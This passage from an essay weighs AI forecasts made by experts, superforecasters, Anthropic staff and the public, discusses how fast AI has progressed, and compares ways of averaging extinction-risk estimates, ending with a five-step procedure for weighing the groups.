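Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. All four results mostly reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, so the table is closer to a single result favoring the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

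The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was about twice the superforecasters', and both were far too high. Perhaps experts simply tend to expect faster progress in technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate elsewhere.

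The superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster in either group failed to beat two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. If the most accurate forecasters had been the most worried about AI, or the least worried, that would have been useful evidence.

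Newer records mostly confirm that people underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics. An OpenAI model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof.

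Todd has long argued that AI might advance quickly, so he had a stake in the verdict, and he chose which forecasts to include. Still, he reports his own misses, and the largest errors are too big to be explained by his stake or his choice of forecasts. The forecasters who expected slower progress were also right about some things. Most of them, like Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

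Insiders have made mistakes in both directions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the computing power AI would need to forecast when it would be as capable as people, and her forecast centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of her premises held up well but that the date now looks about twenty years too late. The team behind AI 2027 predicted faster progress than actually occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress ran at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent.

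Experts have kept underestimating progress on some questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The Navier–Stokes proof came in 2026, ten months after the paper was published. That didn't contradict the forecast, but few of the experts can have expected it so soon.

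*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports the same panel's answers to further questions in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AI can outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical job at a reasonable cost. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote such dates without the condition, but 80 percent times one half gives the experts only about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so they reach even odds later. However, most of the panel might take years to agree that such AI exists, and everyone answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

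Superforecasters no longer seem to lag behind experts in what they expect of AI. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, they raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. An Advocate who dismisses superforecasters for their 2022 views should check whether they still hold them.

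### Why the pace of progress doesn't settle the question of catastrophe

A forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median skeptic already gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. If she became certain of this and changed nothing else, her 0.12 percent risk estimate would rise to only about 0.13 percent. She disagrees with the concerned group mainly about what would happen after AI reached that level, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that.

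The speed of AI progress matters somewhat, because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix problems, and AI experts expect more danger if progress is rapid. But many people expect AI to change the world a great deal and expect the change to go well. On the 2026 panel, 70 percent of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public.

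Waiting a few years won't show who is right about extinction either. If the risk by 2100 is 20 percent, spread evenly over the years, humanity has about a 98.5 percent chance of surviving the next five. If the risk is 0.12 percent, the chance is almost 100 percent. Survival until 2031 is therefore only about 1.5 percent more likely if the skeptics are right, so it would be weak evidence for their view. Warning signs, such as AI systems that escape control and do serious damage, would be much more informative.

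Superforecasters are skilled, but at a different kind of question from whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters were as reliable about events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters were about events 60 days away. AI forecasters now match superforecasters on ordinary questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander says we still need to learn how that success declines on other kinds of question. The same is true of human forecasters, and the extinction question is among the least ordinary.

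### A company's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) shows how people can agree about the present and disagree about the future. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. The staff are insiders in the ordinary sense, since they build AI and use it every day, but many of them may not have studied the arguments about catastrophe.

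TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report, says that about a quarter of Anthropic staff and a similar share of the public thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. Ninety-one percent of staff and 39 percent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Depending on the task, between 19 and 40 percent of the public said AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2 percent of staff for any task.

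TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access to models explained the gap, the staff should also have rated today's AI more highly. But someone who has watched several unreleased models arrive in a year may agree with everyone else about what AI can do now and still know more about how fast it is improving. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report on the survey, mentions early access as one possible reason for the difference. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to the groups' different experience of AI. They point out that people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the increase was about the same in both groups. So the groups seem to reason about jobs in the same way and differ mostly about how capable AI will become.

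People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and the company's success affects its employees' pay. Among Americans who regularly used AI at work, 56 percent expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28 percent of those who had never used it. Among Anthropic's staff, 96 percent did. Using AI may raise people's expectations, or high expectations may lead people to use it more. Anthropic could learn more by asking new employees the same questions on their first day and again a year later. If they arrive with the same expectations as everyone else there, those expectations don't come from working with AI at the company.

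The public has since moved a little toward the staff. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports a September survey in which 44 percent of respondents expected a Nobel-level discovery. The staff are probably closer to the truth about how fast AI will improve, judging by the last two years. Their answers don't show whether advanced AI would be dangerous, because the questions weren't about that.

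### Averaging 20 percent and 0.12 percent

A reader who can't decide between two groups may want to average their estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group finished with a median of 20 percent and the skeptics with a median of 0.12 percent, which gives a simple average of about 10 percent.

Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which combines them by multiplying instead of adding. A 20 percent chance is odds of 4 to 1 against, and 0.12 percent is about 832 to 1 against. The square root of 4 times 832 is about 58, so the combined odds are about 58 to 1 against, or 1.7 percent. That is about a sixth of the plain average, though the experts and their weights are the same.

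The arithmetic mean makes sense if you think one group has the right figure but can't tell which. If one group puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at almost nothing, giving each a 50 percent chance of being right yields a risk of about 10 percent. The geometric mean makes more sense if you think both groups are partly wrong and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. For AI risk, it's hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth.

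The choice of rule hardly matters when the estimates are moderate. Adam's 80 percent and Beatrice's 40 percent have a plain average of 60 percent, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 62 percent. The choice matters a great deal when one estimate is close to zero, as this table shows.

| Weight on the concerned group | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.45% |
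| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

Someone who mostly trusts the skeptics and takes a plain average gets 5.1 percent, while someone who mostly trusts the concerned group and takes the geometric mean gets 6.2 percent. These results are close even though the two people favor opposite groups, so the choice of averaging rule matters about as much as the choice of experts.

Each rule also has a weakness that one side could exploit. The plain average barely depends on how confident the skeptics are. If they had said 0.0012 percent, a hundred times less, it would still be about 10 percent. The geometric mean would fall to 0.17 percent, so a few people who give absurdly low numbers can lower it sharply. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts worked well on the tournament's short-run questions. But with 11 people on each side and nobody in between, the median falls between the two groups,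 and one more participant would move it to that person's side.

Averaging can't fix mistakes that everyone in a group shares. Lewis notes that the average of 100 independent guesses about the number of sweets in a jar is typically off by a tenth as much as a single guess. But if Insiders all joined because they liked the same argument, or Outsiders have all missed the same argument, asking 100 more of them won't help.

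### A procedure for weighing them

A reader who wants to weigh Insiders and Outsiders fairly could go through these steps.

1. **Fix the standard of engagement before looking at anyone's conclusion.** She might require that a person can summarize the arguments accurately and say which step he doubts or finds most convincing. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project would probably pass. Many people who answer surveys might pass too, but she can't tell from a percentage, so she should give their answers some weight without treating them as informed agreement or informed dissent.

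2. **Ask how people entered the group and how they left.** She wants to know who invited them, what they already believed, and how many gave up. The institute chose both of its groups partly for the views they already held, so neither shows what a typical capable person would conclude. If nobody recorded who left, as with most reading groups and companies, she should rely less on the agreement of those who remain.

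3. **Look for engaged dissenters and for converts in both directions.** Dissenters can tell her where the case is weakest. Converts are most useful if they had something to lose by changing their minds. Krueger and Bengio became more worried about AI, and Zack Korman became less so. But anyone can collect a few such stories, and she should try to find out how many people on each side had the chance to convert and didn't.

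4. **Check records and incentives.** She should match each record to the step it bears on. People who expected fast progress deserve more weight on when advanced AI will arrive, but nobody has a record on whether people could control it. For incentives, she can ask what would happen to a person's job, income and friendships if he changed his mind, and she should ask this about the experts she likes as well.

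5. **Then weigh them, with more than one rule.** If the first four steps give her no reason to favor either of the institute's groups, she should give them equal weight, and her estimate will be somewhere between about 2 and 10 percent. If she would make the same decision at both ends of that range, she doesn't need to choose a rule. If she wouldn't, she should think harder about whether one group is simply right or both are partly wrong, because hearing from more experts of the same kinds won't tell her.
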